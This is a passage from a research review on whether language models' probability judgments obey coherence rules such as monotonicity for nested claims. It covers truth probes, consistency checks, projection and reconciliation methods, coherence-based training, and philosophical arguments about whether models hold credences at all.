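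On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", but they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics.

Even a perfect AUROC leaves the monotonicity rule untested, because it compares true statements with false ones and never a combined claim with its own parts. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 0.80 | 0.10 |
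| Two statements joined by "and" | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The AUROC is 1 for both kinds of statement, but every combined claim scores higher than at least one of its parts. If the combined claim is true, it gets 0.90 and each part gets 0.80. If it is false, it gets 0.20 and at least one part gets 0.10. The AUROC can also be 1 when the scores of a statement and its negation add up to far more or less than 1.

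### Why a probe's score is not simply a credence

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read its activations. Many probes measure how far a statement lies from a dividing line, and rescaling this distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. Probes also learn from human labels, so they may detect what people consider true even where the model's own information differs.

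Most probes treat "false" as the exact opposite of "true". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models and found that the models represent the two differently and have a third signal for statements that are neither, such as claims about invented cities. A probe with only two answers has to classify these statements as true or false.

There may also be more than one direction to choose from. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) removed directions from models' activations to see whether the models would then answer factual questions wrongly. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found five directions at right angles to each other, and removing these directions or mixtures of them flipped the answer every time. If all five affect the answer, it is unclear which one's score is the model's credence, and two of them might rank the claims in the same nested chain differently.

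Probes trained on probabilities instead of labels can fail to generalize. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes linear probes trained to predict the true probabilities of events, which were almost perfect on the training events but failed on new ones. The paper's alternative uses constraints from the axioms of probability. This may recover better estimates, but the method pushes them towards coherence, so they can't show that the model itself was coherent.

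### The nearest thing to a nested-chain test

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closest to testing the monotonicity rule with probes. They used 12 models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Their probes divide each statement's score between "true", "false" and "neither". They scored a statement P, another statement x, and the sentence "Given x, P".

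These researchers use a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" is true only if P is true, and is neither true nor false if x is false. The "true" score for "Given x, P" must therefore not exceed that of P, which is the monotonicity rule for this pair. An ordinary conditional probability, by contrast, can be higher than the probability of P alone. The three-valued logic also imposes three other inequalities on the scores.

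For any combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four inequalities exactly, but the errors were mostly small. The typical adjustment needed to make the nine scores coherent was 1.5 percentage points per score for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. One of the inequalities requires the "false" score for "Given x, P" to be no higher than the one for P. When the probe classifies P as true, both scores are close to zero, so a difference of a tenth of a point can violate this inequality.

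The 0.21% covers all four inequalities, so it doesn't give the violation rate for the one that matters here. The small adjustments are also not clear evidence of a coherent model, because the researchers trained a separate probe for the "Given x, P" sentences with labels that follow their three-valued logic. The probe may have learned some of the coherence from those labels. The statements are also plain facts about places, drugs and words, so x rarely makes P more convincing in the way that Linda's description does.

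### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to test whether a single probe's score falls as the claims in a nested chain become more specific. Researchers could run this test without much difficulty by training one probe on simple true and false statements about many subjects, then applying it unchanged to nested claims about the populations of little-known towns. The model should be uncertain about these populations, because otherwise most scores would be near 0 or 1.

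| Change to the claim | The score must not | Error that the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 50,000 people" becomes "more than 100,000 people" | Rise | Favouring familiar numbers |
| "Fewer than 50,000 people" becomes "fewer than 100,000 people" | Fall | Lowering the score for any larger number |
| "More than 50,000 people" becomes "more than 50,000 people and a university" | Rise | Rewarding a detail that fits |
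| "More than 50,000 people" becomes "more than 50,000 people or a university" | Fall | Lowering the score for any longer sentence |

The second and fourth changes are needed because a probe could pass the other two by accident. For example, a probe that tracked string probability would pass the "and" test but fail the "or" test, because both changes add words, which lowers the string's probability. Replacing the university with an irrelevant detail, such as a twin town in Norway, would show whether reversals depend on the detail being convincing.

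A reversed pair could still result from an error in the probe. The researchers could train ten probes on different samples of statements and count only the reversals on which all ten agree. They should also ask the same model to state its probabilities. If the probes scored the specific claim no higher than the general one but the stated probabilities were reversed, the model's activations would contain the correct order but its answers would not reflect it. If both the probe scores and the stated probabilities rose when the claim added that the town has a university, but not when it added that the town has a twin town, the plausibility hypothesis would apply to the model's internal representations as well as to its answers.

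## Attempts to make forecasts consistent

Models usually give more consistent answers when they are given related claims together, but they may just be fitting their later answers to their first. Researchers have therefore also tried adjusting separately made forecasts to make them consistent, and training models whose forecasts need less adjustment.

### Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set

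The simplest repair is projection, which replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set, usually the one that minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

Take the election pair again, with 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the reversal moves both numbers to a common value r, which has to minimize:

(r − 0.40)² + (r − 0.50)²

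The minimum is halfway, at r = 0.45, so both forecasts become 0.45.

As Yuan and colleagues point out, whether projection helps depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, each forecast was ten points off and is now five points off. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was right and is now five points off, while the second has improved from 20 points off to 15. Projection moves both forecasts by the same amount because it uses no information about which was better.

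The total score of the two election forecasts improves whichever outcome occurs. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which guarantees that projected forecasts get a better total score than the inconsistent ones whatever happens, provided the distance used for the projection matches the scoring rule. Squared distance matches the Brier score, so the theorem covers the election pair.

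| Result | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| She wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent set brings them closer to the actual result, whichever result occurs. The consistent sets form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two consistent sets is also consistent. Moving from outside a convex region to its nearest point reduces the distance to every point inside it. Those points include every possible result, because each result is itself a consistent set of forecasts, made up of ones and zeros.

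The guaranteed gain is only the squared distance moved, here 0.005. It applies to the total for both claims, so the forecast for a win by at least 1% can still get worse. The repair also always gives both claims the same probability when a reversed pair breaks no other rule. If both have a probability of 0.45, a win by at least 1% but less than 5% has a probability of zero, which no sensible forecaster would believe.

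The choice of distance matters most for rare events. Under squared distance, forecasts of 2% for a general claim and 12% for a specific one both become 7%. Under the distance that matches logarithmic scoring, both become about 5%, because minimizing it averages the log odds.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applied projection to a small language model's answers to factual questions. Projection raised the share of right answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases. This is consistent with the theorem, because squared error can fall even when fewer answers are right. If a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another, moving both to 0.45 lowers the total squared error, but both answers are now below 0.5 and therefore wrong, whereas one was right before.

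### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a system, ArbitrageForecaster, that makes this kind of correction for one question at a time:

1. A language model writes one or more related questions, such as the question's negation.
2. The base forecaster, GPT-4o mini, answers each question separately.
3. The system calculates the consistent prices to which a trader in the logarithmic market would move these answers, and returns the price for the original question.

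For example, suppose GPT-4o mini gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. The second answer implies 40% for the event, so the system returns about 45%.

The system's forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the base forecaster gives a question 50%, a rewording of it 60% and a rewording of the rewording 70%. The system compares each question with the next, so it returns about 55% for the first and 65% for the second. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure, using each round's adjusted forecasts as input to the next. They proved that if the forecasts converge over repeated rounds, the inconsistency on the targeted check shrinks to zero.

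Covering all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. The researchers estimated a cost of about two cents per question for one round and $2,500 per question for four. They therefore targeted only negation, paraphrase, those two together, and the expected-evidence rule. Under that rule, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities if some other event does or doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is.

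The table shows how often the forecasts for news questions failed some of the checks after four rounds. For expected evidence, a round means consulting one more related event.

| Targeted check | Negation | Paraphrase | Entailment | Conjunction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 10% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 3% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 2% | 12% | 0.175 |
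| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 0.173 |

The system did much better on negation and paraphrase when it targeted them, but it did not reliably improve on other checks. Targeting negation more than tripled the failure rate on conjunction and raised the failure rate on the conditional probability check from 88% to 96%.

One possible cause is that GPT-4o mini gave too little probability to complicated negations. Suppose it gives "A" 20% and "not A" 80%, which add up to 100%, but gives "A and B" 10% and "not both A and B" only 60%. The correction leaves "A" at 20% and raises "A and B" to 21%, so the forecasts now violate the monotonicity rule, which they satisfied before.

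Entailment failures fell in every version, even though the system wasn't designed to reduce them. This is probably because each final forecast combines several answers, which reduces random error, so fewer pairs of claims with similar probabilities end up in the wrong order. If so, the system became no better at recognizing which claims entail others.

The Brier score, which measures accuracy, improved by 5% to 7% when the system targeted paraphrase or expected evidence, but got about 9% worse when it targeted negation. Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the worse result, because its guarantee covers the total score for a group of related questions, and the researchers scored only the original question in each group.

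### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Projection treats forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 the same way, even if one is based on recent polls and the other on a guess. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to adjust each forecast using the reasons behind it.

The original questions came from ForecastBench. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both a negation and a nested chain of questions that included the original. Where possible, it also wrote a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The resulting clusters contained about seven questions on average.

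OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately, with access to web search. To keep the outcomes out of its search results, the researchers limited the search to sources published before the question was released and blocked prediction markets. For each question, GPT-5.1 gave a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.

Finally, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model, read all the forecasts and explanations in a cluster and produced a new probability for each question. The researchers trained it to minimize a loss with three parts:

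loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × mean squared change + 0.33 × inconsistency

The first part rewards accuracy, and covers only the original questions because the researchers didn't have outcomes for most of the others. The second part keeps the new forecasts close to GPT-5.1's. The third part averages the violations of three rules:

- For a negation, the violation is (p + p′ − 1)², where p and p′ are the two probabilities.
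- For a set of exclusive alternatives, it is (Σp − 1)².
- For a nested chain, it is five times the mean shortfall, the average amount by which a more specific claim exceeds the next more general one.

The test set had 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026, after Qwen's release. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The two groups count equally in the results. The figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

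| Measure | GPT-5.1 alone | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Squared error on negations | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Squared error on exclusive alternatives | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Mean shortfall on nested chains | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −83% |

GPT-5.1's inconsistency made its forecasts less accurate. Forecasting an event is the same problem as forecasting its negation, so a coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score on both. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations. After reconciliation, the scores improved to 0.138 and 0.141.

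### Separate sources of accuracy and consistency

The researchers compared their method with simpler alternatives, and with versions of itself that lacked one component.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in mean shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −24% |
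| Making every forecast more extreme | +1.7% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and the rules | +4.0% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Full method without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of a cluster | −8.9% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and reasoning | −5.8% | −2% |

Without the reasoning behind the forecasts, the method lost most of its gain in accuracy but hardly any of its gain in consistency. The trained model then did about as well as projection, a purely arithmetic method. Reading the reasoning apparently helped the model identify the more reliable forecasts, but it needed only the numbers to make them consistent.

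Two other variations count against the idea that consistency makes forecasts accurate. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the inconsistency penalty, or when they replaced the related questions with ten forecasts of the same question, and neither difference in Brier score was statistically significant. As Yuan and colleagues say, they needed all the components to improve accuracy and consistency together. But the gain in accuracy came mainly from weighing several pieces of reasoning, while the penalty made the forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing their accuracy.

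Even the full method's advantage in accuracy over simple averaging is uncertain. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question, without any training, improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The full method improved it by 9.3%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The full method's forecasts were clearly more consistent than the averaged ones.

Noise seems to account for much of GPT-5.1's inconsistency on nested chains, but probably not all of it. Averaging ten answers cut the mean shortfall by 53%. If GPT-5.1's average answers were always in the right order and only normally distributed noise put individual answers in the wrong order, averaging would have divided the noise by √10 and cut the shortfall by at least 68%.

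### How a small shortfall can hide many violations

Yuan and colleagues report a mean shortfall of 0.0186, averaged over every link, including those in the right order. This mean equals the share of links reversed multiplied by the average size of a reversal. They don't report either factor separately, so the same small mean could come from many small reversals or a few large ones.

| If every reversal were | Links reversed before | Links reversed after |
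|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 9% | 2% |
| 10 points | 19% | 3% |
| 5 points | 37% | 6% |
| 2 points | 93% | 16% |

The share of chains with a violation would be higher still. Judging by the number of questions in the test set, the average chain had four or five links. If 19% of links were reversed, independently of each other, more than half of all chains would contain at least one reversal. If 3% were reversed, between 11% and 15% of chains would.

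The mean shortfall could fall while the number of violations rises. Suppose GPT-5.1 gives 1% to each of three unlikely claims in a chain. Ties don't count as violations, so there are none. The trained model's forecasts come from token probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so it might give 1.02%, 1.05% and 0.98%. One of the two links is reversed, but the mean shortfall is only 0.00015, too small for the training penalty to discourage. Reversals this small hardly matter to anyone using the forecasts, but the 83% reduction is in the average size of the errors and doesn't mean that 83% of the violations disappeared.

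### Coherence as a training objective

Yuan's team trained one model to correct another model's answers. A more ambitious approach is to train the forecaster itself to be coherent. Betz and Richardson tested a version of this in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), using small language models that learned an artificial language from scratch. Each sentence in the language stated only that one of 200 objects came before or after another. Each training text was internally consistent, but different texts could contradict each other.

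The models remained inconsistent after learning from consistent texts. Some violated more than 15% of the constraints of the form "if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c". The researchers then trained each model on texts it had written based on its own beliefs. This self-training reduced those violations and made the models' probabilities more coherent.

It didn't improve the overall measure of entailment. If some premises entail a conclusion, a model's credence in the conclusion given those premises should be 1, but it was often much lower. Betz and Richardson found that this happened mainly when the model's initial credence in the conclusion was very low. These errors are somewhat excusable. By the monotonicity rule, a model that gives a conclusion almost no probability can't give the premises any more, so its credence in the conclusion is conditional on premises it rates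 as practically impossible.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why ordinary training can leave a model incoherent. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it write 60% of formal texts and only 40% of informal ones. A perfect predictor of the next word will give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after an informal one. Both numbers correctly predict what people write, but they can't both be one agent's credence in the claim. More training text won't remove the difference, because training only rewards the model for predicting each text in its own style. The same process could make a model give a specific claim a higher probability than the general claim it entails, if the specific claim sounds more like the writing of people who believe it than the general claim does.

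Dragonevskiy adds a training penalty equal to the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim asked in Russian and in English. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the first experiment added this penalty to ordinary training on facts, the guaranteed profit on negations almost vanished, but two of the four runs collapsed. Collapsed models either gave every claim 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

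Adding a Brier score for claims with known answers made the training more reliable. Eight of ten runs were stable, and the models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the penalty. Coherence also improved on an ordering rule that the training hadn't covered. But in the first experiment, the average guaranteed profit on conjunctions barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after it. The conjunction rule was the untrained rule closest to the monotonicity rule. As with ArbitrageForecaster, the gains didn't extend to every related rule.

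Another proposal from 2026, by Andrews, who also worked on the Dutch-book tests of share forecasts, would use coherence as a training signal. A linear program can calculate the penalties for incoherence from a model's answers alone, without knowing the correct ones. This is appealing for forecasting because researchers could train on questions about 2040 without waiting for the outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that the proposal includes no training experiments.

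A model can satisfy the penalty with uninformative forecasts. Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes their paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. Such a forecaster passes seven of their ten checks in all, including entailment, which allows ties, and fails only the separate-parts check and the two conditional checks. Training on nested chains alone would be especially risky, because any constant answer would incur no penalty.

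Extreme answers can also look coherent. Dragonevskiy found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no measured incoherence on most kinds of claim before any special training, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. A coherence penalty therefore needs to be combined with an accuracy term, at least for some questions with known answers. Yuan's team used a loss that includes an accuracy term and also discourages large departures from the original forecasts.

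### Backing off to a less specific claim

A system can use nested claims to decide how specific an answer to give, rather than to correct its probabilities. If a model's confidence that someone was born in Kyiv is too low, it can give the birthplace as Ukraine instead. The monotonicity rule justifies the less specific answer, which must be at least as probable.

Inconsistent probabilities can defeat the purpose of filtering claims by probability. Suppose a system publishes only claims to which its model gives a probability of at least 80%. If the model gives 82% to a win by at least 5% and 75% to a win by at least 1%, the system would publish the riskier claim and reject the safer one.

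In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme developed a method that avoids asking for such probabilities. They had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times and grouped answers with the same meaning. The method starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set contains a chosen share of the 100 answers. A language model then writes a claim broad enough to cover the set. In one example, the model answers "Los Angeles", "Chicago" and "New York" when asked for the largest American city, and the method gives the broader answer "a coastal city".

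Here the credence in a set of answers is the sum of their frequencies. Adding an answer never lowers the sum, so these credences obey the monotonicity rule regardless of what probabilities the model would state if asked.

The method doesn't guarantee that each claim the language model writes fits exactly the answers in the intended set, or that each claim entails the next. One of the researchers checked 53 examples by hand and found that 81% of the answers that fitted the written claim belonged to the intended set, and 91% of the answers in the set fitted the claim. The researchers therefore chose a calibration procedure that works even if errors don't become rarer as claims get vaguer. They test each level of vagueness on questions with known answers, and accept only levels whose error rate is reliably below a chosen limit.

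On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this let Llama give correct answers more often than GPT-4o, a much stronger model that gets 38.2% right. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Llama's answers were less specific. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, it first answered Kyiv and later "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", both of which were wrong. The answer became correct only when the method dropped "central or eastern", which left it with little information. The researchers' measure of how much information the answers contained fell steadily as the sets grew.

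The full procedure needs many model calls per question, so the researchers also trained Llama to rewrite claims in one step, using about 3,800 rewrites that the full procedure had produced. The trained versions adjusted claims from biographies to a requested level of confidence fairly well. Without this training, Llama did not reliably follow an instruction to make a claim less specific until the claim reached that level.

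## What violations show about a model's beliefs

Language models sometimes break the monotonicity rule, but this doesn't prove that they lack a consistent picture of the world. A violation shows that a model's beliefs are incoherent, that its reported probabilities don't match its beliefs, or both. Similarly, if a surveyor measures a field at 80 metres and half of the same field at 85, at least one measurement is wrong, but the field still has a definite length.

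Matta and colleagues propose a way to tell whether violations come from the elicitation method or the model's beliefs. They check whether a method gives the same credence when only the wording changes. If a method passes and the violations remain, they attribute the violations to the model's beliefs. None of their methods clearly passes. Sampling frequency, which produced their 31% violation rate, changed by 16 points on average between two wordings of the same question. Verbalized confidence changed by only 2.5 points, but only because nearly all the scores were close to 1, and it gave very different scores to answers with the same meaning. A failed check doesn't show that the model's beliefs are coherent, since a model with incoherent beliefs could also give different answers to two wordings.

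### Four explanations

A model with coherent credences could still break the rule because its answers contain random errors. It could also distort its credences systematically when it turns them into numbers, for example by favouring the middle of the scale. In both cases the model's credences are coherent, but it reports them inaccurately.

Under the plausibility hypothesis, the number instead reflects how natural the sentence sounds. A fourth possibility is that the model has no set of credences that it uses across conversations. Its weights stay the same, but they may contain only the information it needs to make estimates, so it works out each probability afresh from whatever information the prompt elicits.

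| Explanation | Repeating a question | Asking related claims together | Rewording a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers vary, and averaging removes the violations | Little change, unless the model uses its earlier answers | Answers vary no more than when repeated |
| Distortion | The same violations recur | Little change | Little change, but a new answer format may matter |
| Plausibility of wording | The same violations recur | Violations remain unless the model notices the entailment | Violations disappear when the detail stops being convincing |
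| No shared store | The same violations recur | Violations mostly disappear | Answers shift in no consistent direction |

Noise in the models' answers causes some of the violations, but not all of them. Averaging ten answers roughly halved GPT-5.1's mean shortfall on nested chains, a smaller reduction than we would expect if noise were the only cause. GPT-OSS-120B was incoherent even though it nearly always repeated its answers exactly.

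In another test, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They used the size of the shift in each model's answers to predict which answers were wrong. On arithmetic problems, a right answer scored as more stable than a wrong one 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. When answers were scored by agreement across repeats of the unchanged question, the right one scored higher 86% of the time. On hard factual questions, the figures were 82% and 79%. If the added sentences only produced more noise, the shifts should have predicted errors no better than repetition did. However, the two scores use different formulas, which may explain part of the gap.

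Plausibility explains the results on described people well, since models failed mostly when the added detail fitted the description. But it does little to explain Gemini's reversed answers on how much of Donbass Russia will control.

For dull thresholds like these, the lack of a shared store is a better explanation. Without one, the answers should conflict across conversations and agree within one conversation, which is roughly what happens. Wu and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Even if each view is coherent, the answers can conflict when different prompts call up different views. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model that just adjusts its previous number will also look more consistent when the questions are asked together.

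Distortion is harder to assess, because only a distortion that treats the two claims differently can reverse their order.

An experiment by Dragonevskiy shows how hard it is to tell distortion from the lack of a shared store. He asked Qwen2.5 7B about the same claims in Russian, with the answers "yes" and "no", and in English, with "true" and "false". The model's credences differed between the two versions by about 13 points on average, and by more than 50 points for 13% of the claims. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but not about which of two mountains was higher, where the typical guaranteed profit from bets on claims paired with their negations or paraphrases was 0.43 out of a maximum of 0.5.

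The model may have a settled view about capitals but not about mountains. A preference for one answer word could also produce this pattern. Suppose a format multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20. A credence of 50% becomes 95%, while a credence of 99.9% barely changes. The preference would therefore noticeably distort the answers only where the model is unsure. Any nested chain asked in that format would also stay in the right order.

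### Estimates from a few imagined cases

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found signs of a systematic distortion. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A or B", and each event without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, including these two:

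P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

When people answer such questions, sums with as many plus terms as minus terms average about zero. Sums with one extra plus term come out too high, and sums with two extra are too high by about twice as much. The models' answers followed the same pattern, with smaller errors in larger models. Something seems to add a similar amount to every estimate.

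Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer an explanation for violations in people's judgments. They propose that people estimate how likely an event is by remembering or imagining a few cases and counting how often it happens. The resulting proportion is often too extreme, because a rare event may not occur in any of five imagined cases. So people combine the count with a general prior expectation, which makes the estimate less extreme.

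Let θ be the person's underlying credence, N the number of cases and x the number in which the event happens. The prior works like β extra cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

On average x is Nθ, which gives the formula that Zhu and Griffiths use:

average estimate = N / (N + 2β) × θ + β / (N + 2β)

The last term, β / (N + 2β), is the same for every claim with the same N. If the underlying credences are coherent, they cancel in each sum, leaving only β / (N + 2β) for each plus term in excess of the number of minus terms. With ten cases and β = 1, each of these extra terms adds 0.083 to the sum.

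The formula moves each credence part of the way towards 0.5, and further when N is small. Zhu and Griffiths assume the same N for every claim, so the average estimates for nested claims stay in order. But a more specific event may be harder to imagine. Suppose it gets half as many cases, with β = 1 for both claims.

| | General claim | Specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying credence | 0.10 | 0.08 |
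| Imagined cases | 10 | 5 |
| Calculation | 10/12 × 0.10 + 1/12 | 5/7 × 0.08 + 1/7 |
| Average estimate | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The underlying credences obey the monotonicity rule, but single estimates would be in the wrong order about 55% of the time. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers wouldn't fix this, because the average estimates are also in the wrong order. Coherent beliefs can therefore produce a violation that persists after averaging.

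It is much less certain whether this happens in language models. The account predicts average reversals only when the credence in the specific claim is below 50%. Above 50%, the prior lowers both estimates, but it lowers the specific one more than the general one. Under this account, the average estimate therefore can't be 80% for the stricter Donbass claim and 60% for the looser one.

The account also predicts that repeated answers will vary, with a standard deviation of eight or nine points in the worked example. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly vary, so for the account to hold, the model would have to generate the same cases every time it got the same prompt. Its errors would then depend on the prompt, much as they would if it had no shared store.

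Other mechanisms produce the same sums. In a rival account, people misread some cases at random. If they misread one in ten, an event with a credence of 10% gets an average estimate of 18%. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results don't distinguish between the two accounts. They also note that someone who answers 0.5 to everything produces similar deviations, but they consider this unrealistic because answers vary. A model that often defaults to numbers near 0.5 would also produce them.

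They prefer the sampling account because a perfect next-word predictor can be described mathematically as inferring a hidden quantity, such as an event's probability, from the prompt. This is more an analogy than a mechanism, and it doesn't identify anything inside a model that corresponds to an imagined case. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* describes a method for estimating how many cases a person imagines from how much their repeated answers vary. Researchers could apply it to models by asking about general and specific claims many times and checking whether the answers about specific claims vary as if they were based on fewer cases.

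### Whether models have credences at all

The four explanations above assume that a model's answers may reflect beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers are entitled to assume this in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, because developers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

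Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Credences might explain how models reason about space, for example, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Probes can extract information about truth from a model's activations, but that information needn't be a belief. In principle, a probe could instead be picking up desires that happen to correlate with what is true.

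Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. A verbalized probability is one of several numbers the model might have written. A sampling frequency depends on the temperature, which the user chooses, although Keeling and Street suggest that the setting used in training might be a natural choice. A yes/no probability depends on which words are counted. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

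Changing the temperature can't change which of two nested claims gets the higher probability, at least when the reply is a single "yes" or "no", because it only raises the odds of "yes" against "no" to some power. If a model gives the claims 60% and 55%, halving the temperature changes these to 69% and 60%. Hedged replies like "probably" are a more serious problem for the monotonicity rule, because a model may use them more for one claim than for the other.

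If models have no credences, their violations don't reveal irrational beliefs. The violations still matter to anyone who uses the forecasts, such as a campaign manager who gets two conflicting probabilities.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the standards of rationality don't apply to some language models, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A model that has learned only to predict text succeeds when it predicts text well. Since people contradict each other in writing, good predictions may require incoherent answers, which would not be errors for such a model.

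They think this changes when developers train a model to be truthful. The function of its internal states is then to be true, and on this view that function distinguishes a belief from something merely imagined. A system meant to represent the truth has a reason to be coherent, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

Hofweber and colleagues assign credences to such a model using the normalized yes/no probability, extended to other ways of agreeing and disagreeing. They leave out remarks such as "I am quite sure" because, in their view, these describe the model's confidence, and whether they match its credence is a separate question. Their approach partly answers Keeling and Street's worry about "probably", but only because they decided not to count the word.

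Human raters reward replies they believe to be true, but they also reward replies for being helpful or elegant. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between these ratings and truth may be too indirect for their account. Even if it is close enough, their account makes violations hard to interpret. The same model has learned from contradictory text and from training for truthfulness, so an incoherent answer could mean that it failed to be rational or that it successfully imitated its training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control, and report that in their early experiments of this kind, a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was.

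### An argument that models can never be fully rational

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the problem comes from predicting the next word, so more training can't remove it. He starts with a model whose token probabilities are coherent. It gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked about A, 40% when asked about B and 80% when asked about "A or B". If it always writes its most likely word, it answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", which is inconsistent.

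Goldstein says the same happens when a model states probabilities. The model gives the number most likely to follow the question rather than working out how likely the event is. This could lead it to give a specific claim a higher probability than the general claim it entails. Suppose, for example, that a model is unsure which of three analyses of an election is right.

| Analysis | Model's credence that it is right | "She wins by at least 1%" | "She wins by at least 5%" |
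|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Moderate | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each analysis satisfies the monotonicity rule. But the most likely number for the 1% claim is 40%, and the most likely number for the 5% claim is 45%, because two analyses agree on it. A model that writes the most likely number for each claim will therefore break the rule.

In this case, the averages weighted by the credences in the three analyses are 49% for the general claim and 35% for the specific one. A researcher who averaged over the number tokens, instead of taking the number the model writes, would find no violation. Goldstein replies to proposals of this kind that such internal quantities aren't beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a model's token probabilities produce words without any reference to desire. That may be a good reason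 to doubt that models are agents, but it is compatible with something in the model being coherent.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that Goldstein states. Token probabilities must follow the meaning of the claims, and the model must be uncertain which probability to state. Suppose a next-word predictor were certain of one complete and consistent story about the world, and wrote "100%" for every claim true in the story and "0%" for every other claim. Its forecasts would be coherent, and the argument would fail for it only because it is never unsure which number to write. Goldstein accepts that his results may not apply within a single conversation, where the model can take its earlier answers into account. He suggests that if there is an agent, it may exist only for the length of one conversation. On that view, conflicting answers from two conversations are more like a disagreement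 between two people than one person's incoherence.

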